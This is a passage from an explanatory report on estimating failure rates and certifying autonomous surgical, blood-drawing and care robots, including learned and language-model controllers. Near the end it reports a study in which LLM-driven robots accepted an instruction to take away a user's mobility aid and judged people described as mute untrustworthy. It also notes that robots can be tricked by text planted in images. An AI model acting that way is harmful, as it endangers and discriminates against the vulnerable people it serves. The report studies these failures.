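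Even a small doubt about a safety proof can greatly raise the estimated risk. In a 2025 talk, Strigini considered a system whose developers had "proved" a mishap rate of one in ten million. If there is a 10% chance that the proof is wrong and the true rate is one in 100, the overall probability of a mishap is about one in 1,000. He recommends a backup claim that would hold even if the main one failed. If separate evidence limits the rate to one in 10,000 when the proof is wrong, the overall probability falls to about one in 100,000.

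The method also requires many more trials after a failure. Suppose the developer in the example accepts that no robot of this kind could fail less often than once in a million uses. One failure would then raise the requirement from 830 trials to about 7,700, compared with 4,700 under the classical method. In the worst case, robots that meet the goal almost never fail, so a failure strongly suggests that this robot doesn't meet it.

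Clean trials can even reduce confidence if they might not be independent. Suppose a laboratory runs 50,000 clean trials, all on the same dummy arm. A robot that fails at random once in 10,000 uses would have less than a 1% chance of such a record, whereas a robot that always fails on 1% of arms would have a 99% chance, because the laboratory probably picked an arm on which it works. The longer the clean run, the more it favours the second explanation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows mathematically that clean trials can reduce confidence in this way when the other evidence is weak. Developers should vary the conditions before they add more trials.

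### Simulation, dummies and deliberate faults

Simulation can provide millions of trials cheaply. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the self-driving company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on real roads and over 10 billion in simulation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that a realistic, trusted simulation could make sufficient whole-system testing feasible for some autonomous systems.

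The difficulty is earning that trust. A robot's real failure rate can't exceed the sum of two other rates:

simulated failure rate + rate at which the simulation shows success but the real robot fails

A developer can run the same scenarios in simulation and on hardware to measure how often a run that passes in simulation fails on hardware. If 300 pairs show no such mismatch, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the mismatch rate. A million clean simulated runs would then support an upper bound of about 1% on the real failure rate, and more simulation would not lower it. Showing that mismatches happen less than once in a million runs would take three million physical tests without a mismatch.

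Hu and colleagues' filter failed in 18% of simulated gauze-retrieval runs but in none of the ten real ones. If the real failure rate were also 18%, ten trials without a failure would still happen about 14% of the time. Ten trials are therefore too few to tell whether the simulation was too pessimistic or the real trials were lucky.

Comparing measurements gives more information than comparing passes and failures. If the simulation never underestimates the peak force by more than 2 newtons in 300 paired presses, the developer can require simulated forces to stay at least 2 newtons below the limit. Larger underestimates could still occur in up to 1% of presses.

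Tests on dummies and gel models of the body use the robot's real arm, motors and sensors. At two minutes per needle insertion, a robot could make 3,000 insertions into artificial arms in about 100 hours. But gel models don't flinch as patients might, and 3,000 insertions into a few models cover little of the variety among patients. Combining several methods can cover more. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot that hands a table leg to a person and should let go only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure are right. The robot's developers combined formal verification (mathematical proofs about a model of the system) with simulation-based testing.

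Fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose, is especially useful for testing a monitor. In the earlier example, the feeding robot's controller could fail in one meal in 100 if the monitor caught 99% of its failures. At that rate, testing the monitor on 300 natural failures would take about 30,000 meals. The developer could instead inject 300 failures on a bench and test the controller separately in another 300 meals. If the monitor caught every injected failure and the controller didn't fail in any of those meals, the results would support the limit of one hazardous situation in 10,000 meals with at least 90% confidence.

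This works only if the injected failures resemble real ones. If the 300 injected failures include 30 of each of ten kinds, the monitor could still miss almost 10% of any one kind. If the engineers never inject a fault that disables the controller and the monitor together, the test will not cover the shared failures that made the earlier requirement six times stricter.

Developers can also search for rare failures with methods such as importance sampling, in which the tester includes dangerous cases more often than they occur in real life and then weights the results to match their real frequency. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that researchers have used importance sampling to test self-driving cars.

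Suppose a user has a spasm in one approach in 1,000. If the robot handles 3,000 simulated spasms without a failure, it fails in fewer than one spasm in 1,000, so failures during spasms affect fewer than one approach in a million. If spasms are ten times as common as assumed, that limit rises to one in 100,000. The simulations also don't test the other 999 approaches, or dangers that nobody thought to simulate. McDermid and colleagues therefore say that a safety case has to address whether the scenarios are sufficient.

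### What a software update does to the count

Every calculation so far assumes that the robot stays the same. An update might introduce a fault that none of the earlier trials could have revealed. Even a fix for a known failure can do this, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. Standard statistical methods therefore assume that any change invalidates the earlier evidence. A company that updated its robot monthly and restarted the count each time would need about 100 trials a day, all without a failure, to keep showing a failure rate below one in 1,000.

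When a robot plans with a language model, its software can change without the robot's maker changing it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) counts the model's weights, instructions, filters and routing of requests as part of the tested configuration. It cites research that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. A maker that wants its earlier trials to remain valid evidence should keep using the same version of the model.

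Discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful when the change is small. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of it a developer can keep, given a stated confidence that the new version is no worse. Applied to the robot that needed 830 clean trials, their formula gives these figures:

| Confidence that the update is no worse | New clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 240 |
| 80% | 2,200 |

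At 80%, the new version needs more than twice as many trials as the original, because the calculation for the update replaces the 90% confidence in the original design with a weaker belief about how the two versions compare. If engineers repeat the design analysis for the new version and can again justify 90% confidence, they would do better to assess it from scratch.

In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) describe a kind of change that justifies keeping much more of the evidence from the old version. After this change, which they call an unconditional improvement, the new version is very probably at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. Their example is adding an independent monitor that can trigger a safety action, so that the new system fails only in situations where the old one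 would also have failed. As the old version accumulates operation without failures, confidence in the new one approaches the confidence that the change was an improvement.

Few updates to a learned policy meet this condition, because retraining can improve the robot's behaviour with most patients and worsen it with some. Adding a monitor might not meet it either. For example, a monitor that can make an arm release a patient who is leaning on it adds a new way to cause a fall.

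Moving an unchanged robot to a new setting also raises the question of how much its earlier trials count. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car tested in winter and then used in summer. Given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure counted as only about 120 summer ones. Trials at one hospital could count for just as little at another with different patients. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

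Old evidence is easier to reuse if the records are detailed. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper shows that logs recording only that a failure happened can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when analysts try to be cautious. A useful log for a robot's monitor would include the software version and the situation, and separate missed hazards from needless stops.

Staged release is a practical way to build up evidence after an update. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that a new aircraft type initially needs only enough evidence of safety for its first six months with a small fleet, rather than proof for its whole life. Experience from those months then supports a larger fleet. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose a similar approach for new systems in general in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*.

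If the upper bound on a robot's serious failure rate is one in 1,000 uses, a hospital that limits the first stage to 100 uses should expect at most 0.1 serious failures. Patients in that stage still face more uncertainty than later patients, so the hospital should tell them this and keep staff close enough to intervene.

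## What have tests on tissue, animals and patients shown?

Blood-drawing robots have put needles into thousands of patients. Researchers have tested surgical robots that run on learned policies much less, mostly on animal organs or a few live animals. With samples that small, the true failure rate could be high even if every trial succeeded.

### Simulated and removed organs

Developers often start in simulation, where failures cannot injure anyone. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator to choose between 31 designs of a learned policy that removes a rabbit's appendix with two robot arms. The policy learned from surgeons who operated with ordinary hand-held instruments fitted with motion sensors. Each design was run 16 times. The best one lifted the appendix, reached the right place and closed the instrument's jaws on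 the tissue in 13 runs. In the other three, it forced an instrument more than 10 millimetres out of line with its entry point, which could injure the abdominal wall of a live animal.

Developers commonly check a learned policy by comparing the movements it proposes with a surgeon's recorded movements. This is easier than testing the policy while it controls the robot's arms, but it can favour a more dangerous design. When Yee and colleagues let training change more of the policy's vision network, the average error in the proposed movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs that strained the entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

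The chosen design then worked on a rabbit cadaver for about 18 minutes without straining the entry point. The policy requires the current stage of the operation as an input, but in this test the software meant to identify the stage from the camera image typically jumped to the last one within 11 seconds. For the live operations, the surgeon had to enter the stage by pressing a key.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, tested a longer task at Johns Hopkins University. Their learned policy controls a da Vinci robot as it clips and cuts the two tubes that attach the gallbladder, a central part of gallbladder removal. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains how the policy's two levels work together:

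1. Every three seconds, the upper level takes the five latest camera frames and produces an instruction in words, such as "place second clip on left tube".
2. It also sets a flag that indicates whether the robot has to correct itself. If so, it adds a correction, such as "move right arm to the right".
3. The lower level receives either the instruction or the correction, depending on the flag, and turns it into about two seconds of arm movement.

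To teach the policy to recover, people deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how to get out of them. A video of the result on the project's own page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the clip applier heading for both tubes at once before the upper level redirects it to a single tube.

The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight pig organs that were not used in its training. It corrected itself about six times per organ, according to ZME Science. People loaded the clips and swapped the tools, as a surgical nurse would, but nobody intervened in the robot's movements. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot also succeeded when the researchers changed its starting position and added a blood-like dye.

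The corrections were probably essential. The upper level chose the right next step 97% of the time. If the robot had made one choice per step, and every wrong choice had ruined the operation, it would have completed all 17 steps only about 60% of the time.

Eight successes in eight operations are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%, by the formula given earlier. The 136 steps without a failure give an upper bound of 2.2% per step, which looks better, but a robot that failed in 2.2% of steps would fail in 31% of 17-step operations. Counting steps instead of organs therefore adds no evidence.

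The comparison with human surgery was also small. The robot moved more smoothly than one expert surgeon but took about 41% longer. Axel Krieger, a senior member of the team, told Science Friday that they ran the robot slowly so that they could intervene if something happened. For this comparison, the team modified the instruments not to clip or cut, so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same organs. The comparison therefore cannot show which of them would have damaged less tissue.

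A removed organ also doesn't bleed or move with breathing. Movement alone can make a task harder. Electronics360 reports that another learned system, which guides a needle into a vein at the back of the eye, succeeded in 90% of pig eyes that were still and 83% of those that moved.

### Live animals

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), also from Krieger's team, sewed together two ends of bowel in a live pig in 2022, according to TagTeam's *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot*. Engineers wrote its planning rules by hand, and it relied on a special camera and on markers attached to the tissue. Researchers have since tried to do without these aids by training robots on demonstrations or in simulation. In a live-animal test by a Hong Kong team in 2025, a robot running a policy trained in simulation held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel, according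 to CU Medicine.

In December 2025, the Toumai robot made by Shanghai MicroPort MedBot clamped and cut a pig's bile duct without human control. The pig weighed 30 kilograms, according to the Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*. The robot completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt and corrected the rest itself, according to Firstpost's *China’s AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig*. The test shows that the robot can do the operation, but one success in one animal cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 95%.

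The Chinese Academy of Sciences has run more trials of its eye-injection robot, which Xinhua's *Chinese researchers develop eye surgery robot* (2026) reported in January. Bian, Deng and Li describe three kinds of injection: under the retina, into the central retinal vein and into a branch of that vein. The robot succeeded in all 20 attempts at each kind in removed pig eyes, and in all 16 attempts at each kind in live animals. For each kind of injection, the upper bound on the failure rate is 14% in the pig eyes and 17% in live animals. Pooling all 48 injections in live animals would lower the bound to 6%, but only for that mix of injections, and only if the attempts were independent. Several injections into the same animal would be weaker evidence than the same number in different animals.

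The robot reduced positioning errors by about 80% compared with surgery by hand, and by about 55% compared with a robot that a surgeon steered. Accuracy matters a great deal in the retina, but the next trials should also measure retinal damage and how well patients see afterwards, because ROBODOC's hip patients show that an accurate robot can still leave people worse off.

An earlier system automated only part of the injection. EyeWiki's *Robotic-Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery* reports first-attempt success of up to about 92% in a study of 48 rabbits. The result of 16 out of 16 is weak evidence of a higher success rate, because a robot with a true rate of 92% would have about a one-in-four chance of succeeding 16 times in a row.

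Yee and colleagues also tested their appendix policy on live rabbits. They retrained it on 849 demonstrations from four rabbits and used it on four others. A surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, specified the stage of the operation and could take over at any time. In three rabbits, the robot gripped the appendix, lifted it and cut through it with an electrically heated instrument, without the surgeon touching the arms' controls.

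In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over the robot's left arm with its joints in an awkward position. Software that enforces the joint limits stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals were alive a week later with no visible abnormality.

The safety software also let the policy switch on the cutting current only if five conditions held, including two requests in a row, a closed jaw and a switch controlled by the operator. The jaw stayed closed throughout the 10.8 seconds of cutting. The instruments strayed no more than 0.84 millimetres from their entry points, against a limit of 5 millimetres. The only breaches of that limit that day happened while a person was steering the robot.

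These are good results, but the policy controlled the arms for only 66 seconds in total across the three animals. With one failure in four operations, the upper bound on the failure rate is 75%.

*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes humanoid robots removing the gallbladders of two live pigs while a senior surgeon controlled them from a console. The study therefore provides evidence about the hardware but almost none about autonomous decisions.

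### Robots that draw blood

In August 2026, the FDA authorised Aletta, made by the Dutch company Vitestro, as the first standalone robot to draw blood without an operator's hands on it. The patient positions an arm, and either the patient or a supervisor presses a button. The robot finds a starting point with near-infrared light, searches for a vein with ultrasound, and checks the direction of blood flow to avoid arteries. It then applies a tourniquet, inserts the needle, fills the tubes and puts on a bandage.

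Nobody approves Aletta's choice of vein before the needle goes in, so here it has more autonomy than the Level 3 surgical robots described earlier, whose plans a doctor reviews. However, choosing the wrong vein usually does far less harm than cutting a bone badly. If the patient moves too much, the needle detaches from the machine and the draw stops, which presumably prevents a rigid arm from dragging the needle through the vein.

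*Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (Giesen, 2026) reports the main trial, which took place at three Dutch hospitals. Giesen, who designed the trial, is Vitestro's chief medical officer. epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026) summarises the results. Aletta looked for a vein in 1,743 outpatients. It found none it rated suitable in 110 of them and referred them to a phlebotomist, a person trained to draw blood. It succeeded at the first attempt in 94.5% of the other 1,633.

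The table compares this with other trials in patients or volunteers. The bounds treat each person as independent.

| Robot and trial | People | Success rate | Upper confidence bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers prototype, first human trial | 31 | 87% | 27% |
| Robot at a Shanghai hospital | 6,255 | 94.3% | 6.2% |
| Vitestro, earlier trial phases | 609 | 95% | About 7% |
| Aletta, patients it tried to puncture | 1,633 | 94.5% | 6.5% |
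| Aletta, all patients it scanned | 1,743 | 88.5% | 12.8% |

The Shanghai figure comes from the review *Intelligent blood collection robot* and covers patients who had agreed to use the robot. Medical Device Network reported Vitestro's earlier result.

The prototype succeeded much less often with patients whose veins were hard to reach. Rutgers' *First clinical trial of an automated blood drawing and testing device* reports a success rate of 87% for all 31 participants and 97% for the 25 whose veins were easy to reach, which implies that the robot succeeded with only about three of the other six. *Advancing healthcare through mobile collaboration*, a later survey, gives the 87% as the result for people with difficult veins, which greatly overstates how well the prototype worked for them.

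Aletta succeeded at the first attempt in 92.7% of patients who described their own veins as difficult, while people typically succeed in 75% to 85% of such patients. This comparison favours the robot because its figure excludes patients in whom it could not find a suitable vein, who were probably some of the hardest cases.

Published success rates for trained phlebotomists in the United States range from 93% to 97%. Albert's report on hospitals' experience with the robot mentions a hospital whose own staff succeed at the first attempt about 92% of the time. Aletta does better than those staff if we count only the patients it tried to puncture, but worse if we include the 110 it scanned and did not try to puncture.

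The trial had no group of patients whose blood was drawn by hand, so it can't show how the robot compares with a phlebotomist. A fair trial would randomly assign patients to the robot or a phlebotomist before anyone looked for a vein, then count every patient in their assigned group.

Turning a patient away is safe, in that no needle goes in, but it adds to the staff's work. About one in nine patients needed something more than a single robotic attempt, because the robot either turned them away or missed. The authorisation allows one supervisor to oversee three machines. If all three ran continuously at the trial's average of 2.5 minutes per draw, the supervisor could have about eight such patients an hour. One patient might then faint while the supervisor was drawing another's blood by hand.

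The evidence on harm is reassuring but limited. Adverse events occurred in 0.6% of blood draws, and all were mild. The most common was a vasovagal reaction, a drop in heart rate and blood pressure that can cause fainting. None of the 1,633 patients was seriously injured, which puts the upper bound on the rate of serious injury at about one in 545. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 18 times as many draws without a serious injury.

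About 90% of patients rated the robot's blood draw as no more painful than a manual one, though 18% would prefer a person next time.

### Surgical, walking and feeding robots

In the ROBODOC hip trial, described earlier, surgeons had to take over in 13 of the 74 robotic operations, which puts an upper bound of just over a quarter on the takeover rate. Another 11 patients later dislocated the new hip, so only 50 of the 74, or 68%, had an operation that the robot finished and a hip that stayed in place. If follow-up had ended with surgery, the success rate would have been 82%.

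These figures cannot be applied to the TSolution One, the Level 3 robot that succeeded ROBODOC, because its hardware, software and surgical technique may all differ. But they show that a trial of such a robot should count each time the surgeon takes over and follow patients long enough to detect injuries that appear only once they are walking again.

Exoskeletons need similar trials, since the fractures described earlier come from case reports, which give no injury rate. A trial that counted only falls would miss times when a therapist steadied the wearer. Some of those near-falls could become falls if the wearer later used the device at home with less help.

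Feeding robots have reached only a few people's homes. *FEAST* reported 70 successful transfers out of 76, which would put the upper bound on failed transfers at about 15% if every bite were independent. But the robot fed only two people, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform for someone with a different disability. The researchers also stepped in an average of three times per meal, which the transfer rate doesn't show. A caregiver deciding whether to leave the room would want to know how many whole meals the robot could serve without help.

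There is even less evidence on other care robots that touch people. The dressing robot described earlier was tested with two healthy participants, both from the research group. Qiu and colleagues find that most care robots built on large AI models are designed for conversation, and that few studies cover physical help. Language models in these systems mainly interpret a person's request or give spoken guidance. In one study, a spoken interface let users tell a feeding robot their preferences. The measured benefits are mostly engagement and participation, so these studies provide little evidence about injury.

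### What counts as a failure?

The rabbit operations show how much the answer can change the result. All four rows below describe the same four animals.

| What counts as success | Result | Upper confidence bound on failure |
|---|---|---|
| The animal is alive a week later | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| The policy removes the appendix once it has control | 3 of 3 | 63% |
| The robot removes the appendix in every animal assigned to it | 3 of 4 | 75% |
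| The robot does so without being told the stage of the operation | 0 of 4 | 100% |

Yee and colleagues report that the robot succeeded in three of four rabbits, which seems the fairest summary. They attribute the failure in the fourth rabbit to the arm's controller rather than the learned policy. This distinction helps engineers find the problem, but a patient would need the surgeon's help in either case.

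The last row is harsh, because the team never had the robot identify the stage itself in these operations. It would probably have done badly, though. The stage-recognition software agreed with the surgeon only about 25% of the time, because the camera used in the live operations produced different images from those in the software's training data.

Slips that the robot corrects itself are harder to classify. The gallbladder robot received a perfect score despite such slips, and Toumai was likewise reported to have completed its pig operation. Counting these operations as successes is reasonable if the slips do no damage, such as when the gripper closes on air, but a robot that clips the wrong tube may injure the patient before it corrects the mistake.

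Studies should report slips even when the robot recovers from all of them, because they show how much the robot relies on recovery. The gallbladder robot made about 48 corrections in eight operations and never failed to recover. If bleeding and breathing doubled the number of slips, and each was still as easy to correct, the upper bound on the failure rate per operation would rise from 31% to 53%. Slips in a living body might also be harder to correct, which would raise the bound further.

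Slip rates are hard to compare between robots. Toumai needed more than one attempt at 12% of its steps, while the gallbladder robot corrected itself about six times in 17 steps. Toumai may be more precise, but the difference could also come from how the developers divided the operation into steps or how large a deviation they counted as a slip.

Success rates can also include trials in which a person had to help the robot. The tissue-moving robot described earlier succeeded in 95% of trials when it could ask for help and in 47.5% when it could not. Which figure is relevant to a hospital depends on whether it always has someone ready to help. Neither figure shows whether help came in time to prevent harm, so researchers have to record that separately.

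Trials that end early also need careful interpretation. When Aletta stops before inserting a needle, or software stops a badly placed arm, the safeguard has worked even though the task has failed. Studies overstate a robot's ability if they leave these cases out, and its danger if they count them as injuries.

A single success rate can't fully describe how a robot performed in a trial. Researchers should state how many patients or animals they assigned to the robot, and report the cases it declined, the errors it corrected, the times a person intervened and the injuries. They should define these categories before the trial, because it is tempting to blame the setup after a failure.

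### Patients and conditions missing from the tests

The most important gap in the evidence is frail patients. The authorisation for Aletta covers adult outpatients, and Patient Care Online (2026) notes that it does not establish how well the robot works in children, hospital inpatients or emergencies. The robot did well in older and obese patients, and Giesen argues that the results should therefore apply more widely. This is good evidence about outpatients, but those patients could come to a clinic, put an arm in the machine and hold it still, which a confused or very ill inpatient might not manage.

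Small tests are also likely to miss unusual anatomy. If one gallbladder in 50 had its tubes in an unexpected place, a random sample of eight would have an 85% chance of including none of these. Researchers would need about 149 randomly chosen organs for a 95% chance of including at least one. They could test the robot sooner by seeking out unusual organs or building models of them, but they would still need to know how common each variation is to estimate an overall failure rate.

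The rabbit operations all took place on one day and the feeding robot's home trial lasted five, so both were too short to show what happens when joints wear, a camera drifts out of alignment or caregivers stop paying attention. Aletta has now made more than 6,000 draws, according to Albert. That record is much more useful for finding wear and rare faults, but each patient spends only a few minutes with the robot, so it can't reveal problems that come from daily contact with the same person.

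Staffing can also differ between a trial and normal use. Mayo Clinic in the United States plans to study Aletta on patients who already need a blood test. It will probably have one supervisor for each machine, so a good result would not show that one person can safely oversee three.

In the animal studies, the teams that developed the robots also ran the tests. They know how to set up the robot and may unconsciously avoid situations it handles badly. A second laboratory would be more likely to place an arm awkwardly or use a different camera, the two problems that Yee and colleagues ran into. Yee's team has released its demonstrations, so others can train a policy on the same data. A more demanding test would be for another hospital to run the robot on new animals, with surgeons who had no part in building it.

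## Can decision logic that learns be certified?

Certifying a robot means confirming, usually through an outside body, that it meets stated requirements. Engineers can do much of this for hand-written software by reading and testing the code. They can't read a learned policy in the same way, because training stores its rules as thousands or millions of numbers that mean little to a person. A robot that contains a learned policy may still be certified, but mostly to the extent that its safety does not depend on the policy.

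### What certification relies on for hand-written code

Suppose a feeding robot must stop advancing when the force on its fork exceeds 5 newtons. A programmer writes a line of code that compares the sensor's reading with 5. A tester runs the code with readings of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, and with the sensor unplugged. The developer keeps a record that links the requirement to the line of code and the line to the tests. An inspector can follow these links in both directions to find requirements that haven't been implemented, as well as code that has no requirement and may do something nobody asked for.

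A few tests are enough because the code treats every reading above 5 newtons the same way. If the robot stops at 5.1 newtons, it should also stop at 20. The method isn't perfect, and the tests run by the Therac-25's maker didn't catch the machine's editing fault. But once engineers understood that fault, they could identify the code responsible and change it.

*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for automating part of this work. Engineers write each requirement in a restricted form of English. Software then turns it into a logical statement, checks the statement against a model of the robot's controller, and files the result as evidence. If the controller changes, the software can repeat the checks. The method needs a human-made model of the controller with named states and transitions, and a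 learned policy doesn't come with one.

### Where this breaks down for a learned policy

The contact classifier in *Feel the Bite* learned to tell a spasm from a bite by training on labelled contacts, without the researchers writing a rule for it. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, note that people often treat the data as if they contained the requirements. This is convenient for ordinary cases, which are hard to describe but easy to collect, but it is a serious problem for rare, dangerous events. If the data contain no slow spasms, for example, the requirements omit them too, and no document shows the omission.

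Two examples from medicine show how much depends on the data. The patients whose records trained one model for detecting kidney failure were 93.6% male. Another model, for reading retinal images, made 30% fewer errors after its developers changed how the correct labels were settled, which in effect rewrote the requirement. The same three specialists resolved their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote.

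Tests also reveal less about a learned policy, because it may behave differently between two tested inputs than it does at either one. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance. Testers try it at evenly spaced values of temperature, humidity and rain, and it is safe at all but three points. The results do not show how far the danger extends around those three points, or whether there are other unsafe points between the tested ones.

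Testing more densely soon becomes impractical. If a policy reads ten measurements and each is tested at ten values, there are ten billion combinations. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take about four months, and the gaps between the values would still be wide. A camera image contains many thousands of measurements, so a policy that reads images would have far more combinations to test.

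Very small changes to an image can also alter the robot's action. Suppose a network computes a score from 10,000 pixels, and the robot treats the mouth as open if the score is above zero. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, and adds or subtracts 0.1 times that brightness. Most images score within a few points of zero. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in the worst possible direction, the score shifts by:

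10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10

Nobody would see the change, but it could easily make the network classify a closed mouth as open. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only 0.1, because most of the changes cancel out. A tester who tried only random noise would wrongly conclude that the network was robust. The same effect occurs in real networks, though they are more complicated than this sum.

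Requirements are even harder to specify for reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards by trial and error. Moving a spoon forward by a centimetre may be harmless or dangerous, depending on what the robot does next. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets requirements for whole sequences of actions. In its example, a simulated vehicle must reach its goal on at least 60% of its missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. Engineers can test such a requirement, but they cannot tell from a failed test which action was wrong.

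### Locked, updated and adaptive systems

A locked policy is the easiest kind to certify, because the version that developers tested is the version that treats patients. But patients and their surroundings still change, and this drift can greatly reduce the policy's performance. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, cite a tool for classifying skin lesions that outperformed clinicians on images like those in its training data but did significantly worse on other images. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023), from England's National Health Service, recommends a specific safety requirement to deal with drift.

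A policy that its maker updates is a different system after each release, and the differences can be easy to miss. One maker of breast-screening software said in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) that it tries its model on data from each new site and recalibrates it there if necessary. This is sensible, but two hospitals could then be using differently calibrated versions, and a good record at one would not fully apply to the other. Regulators have responded to updates with predetermined change control plans, which the next section explains.

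An update need not invalidate every safety claim. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting the claims into valid, invalid or uncertain after a change, and repeating the assurance work only for the last two groups. Retraining a feeding robot's policy would leave a claim about the strength of its clutch valid, but would make nearly every claim about how the policy behaves uncertain.

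A policy that adapts continuously never has a final version to test, so the developer would have to show that whatever the robot learns will be safe. This is realistic only if the robot can't learn much. For example, a feeding robot might adjust only its approach speed and its pause before withdrawing, each within a fixed range. Testers could cover those ranges fairly thoroughly, which they could not do if the robot updated thousands of neural network weights after every meal.

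The robot could also collect data by day, test a new version in simulation overnight, and adopt it only if it passes. This replaces continuous adaptation with a series of locked releases, but each test is another chance for an unsafe version to pass by luck. Suppose the test lets through 5% of unsafe versions. If every night's version were unsafe and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass within 30 nights is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The developer would need a stricter test, fewer attempts, or a person who approves each release.

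### General-purpose models that steer robots

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Some now control robots. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, for example, turns camera images and other sensor readings directly into motor commands. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers find out what such models can do only after training them, so a certifier has no full specification to check them against. As noted above, the supplier may also change the model later.

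General-purpose models are not yet reliable at controlling a robot's body. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Even if the episodes were independent, its true failure rate could be almost 48%. A failed episode need not be dangerous, and a model trained for one care task might do much better, but this failure rate is far above those discussed in earlier sections.

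A capable model could also carry out an instruction it should refuse. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as controllers of robots that work around people. All four models tested on open-ended instructions accepted an instruction to take away a user's mobility aid. Some models also labelled people described as "mute" as untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied".

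Those models are at least two years old, and current ones may well refuse the instruction. But refusing would not always be right, since a care robot might properly move a wheelchair aside once its user is in bed. A programmer writing a function for moving wheelchairs would have to decide when the robot may use it, whereas a robot controlled by a language model can meet the situation without anyone having made that decision. Azeem and colleagues propose treating a system that fails such a test as unfit for use until its developers have found and dealt with the cause.

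Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests this kind of judgement. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes the benchmark and an attempt to improve models' scores with "constitutions", which are lists of rules in ordinary language. Automatically amending the rules of one constitution raised agreement with the benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%, so about one judgement in five was still wrong by the benchmark's standard. The rewording changed at least 12% of the judgements, so a certificate would have to cover the exact wording of the rules.

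In a June 2026 review, Qiu and colleagues found that the safeguards used in care are mostly modest. Developers put restrictions in the model's instructions, limit it to approved sources of information, or give it a safe reply for when it is unsure. Qiu and colleagues single out one study for openly reporting that 47% of users' logged inputs ended in the safe reply. Few other studies report how often their systems fail or call for help.

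The people in these tests often differ from the people the robots are for. Adults without disabilities tested an assistive feeding system, and some developers of dementia robots used invented patients or left out people with dementia. A certifier could infer little about a frail user from such tests. Qiu and colleagues expect that care robots will soon work within a limited set of skills and hand over to a person in uncertain cases. A limited set of skills would at least give a certifier a list of actions to examine.

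*Foundation model-enabled healthcare robots* (2026), an article in npj Health Systems, proposes six safety gates for these robots. According to Nandi (2026), in *Six Safety Gates for the Next AI-Powered Healthcare Robots*, the framework recommends safety checks throughout a robot's life and monitoring while it is in use, and requires encryption, access controls and activity logs. The researchers also want testers to try to trick the model with misleading text, images and sounds. Filters should judge the meaning of each input instead of looking for forbidden words, and should cover every type of input the robot receives.

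Covering every type of input matters because a robot that processes images can also read text in them, such as a note on the wall. These measures would probably make attacks harder and expose some mistakes. They would not measure how often the robot errs when nobody is trying to trick it, and the calculations in earlier sections require that error rate. The researchers note that the clearest medical example so far, the gallbladder robot SRT-H, has operated only on removed pig organs.

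### Proving that a network is safe

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a statement holds for every input in a range, including inputs that nobody has tested. As an example, take a tiny network that sets a spoon's speed from its distance to the face. The distance, x, is between 0 and 3 centimetres, and the network has two units:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

speed = a − b, in centimetres per second

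An engineer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 1. A quick method works out the range of each unit separately. Unit a is between 0 and 3 and unit b is between 0 and 2, so the speed seems able to reach 3 − 0 = 3. The proof fails even though the network is safe, because the method doesn't account for a and b rising together.

An exact method splits the problem at x = 1, where b switches on. When x is below 1, b is zero and a is below 1, so the speed is also below 1. When x is 1 or more, the speed is x − (x − 1), which is always 1. Together, the two cases prove that the speed never exceeds 1.

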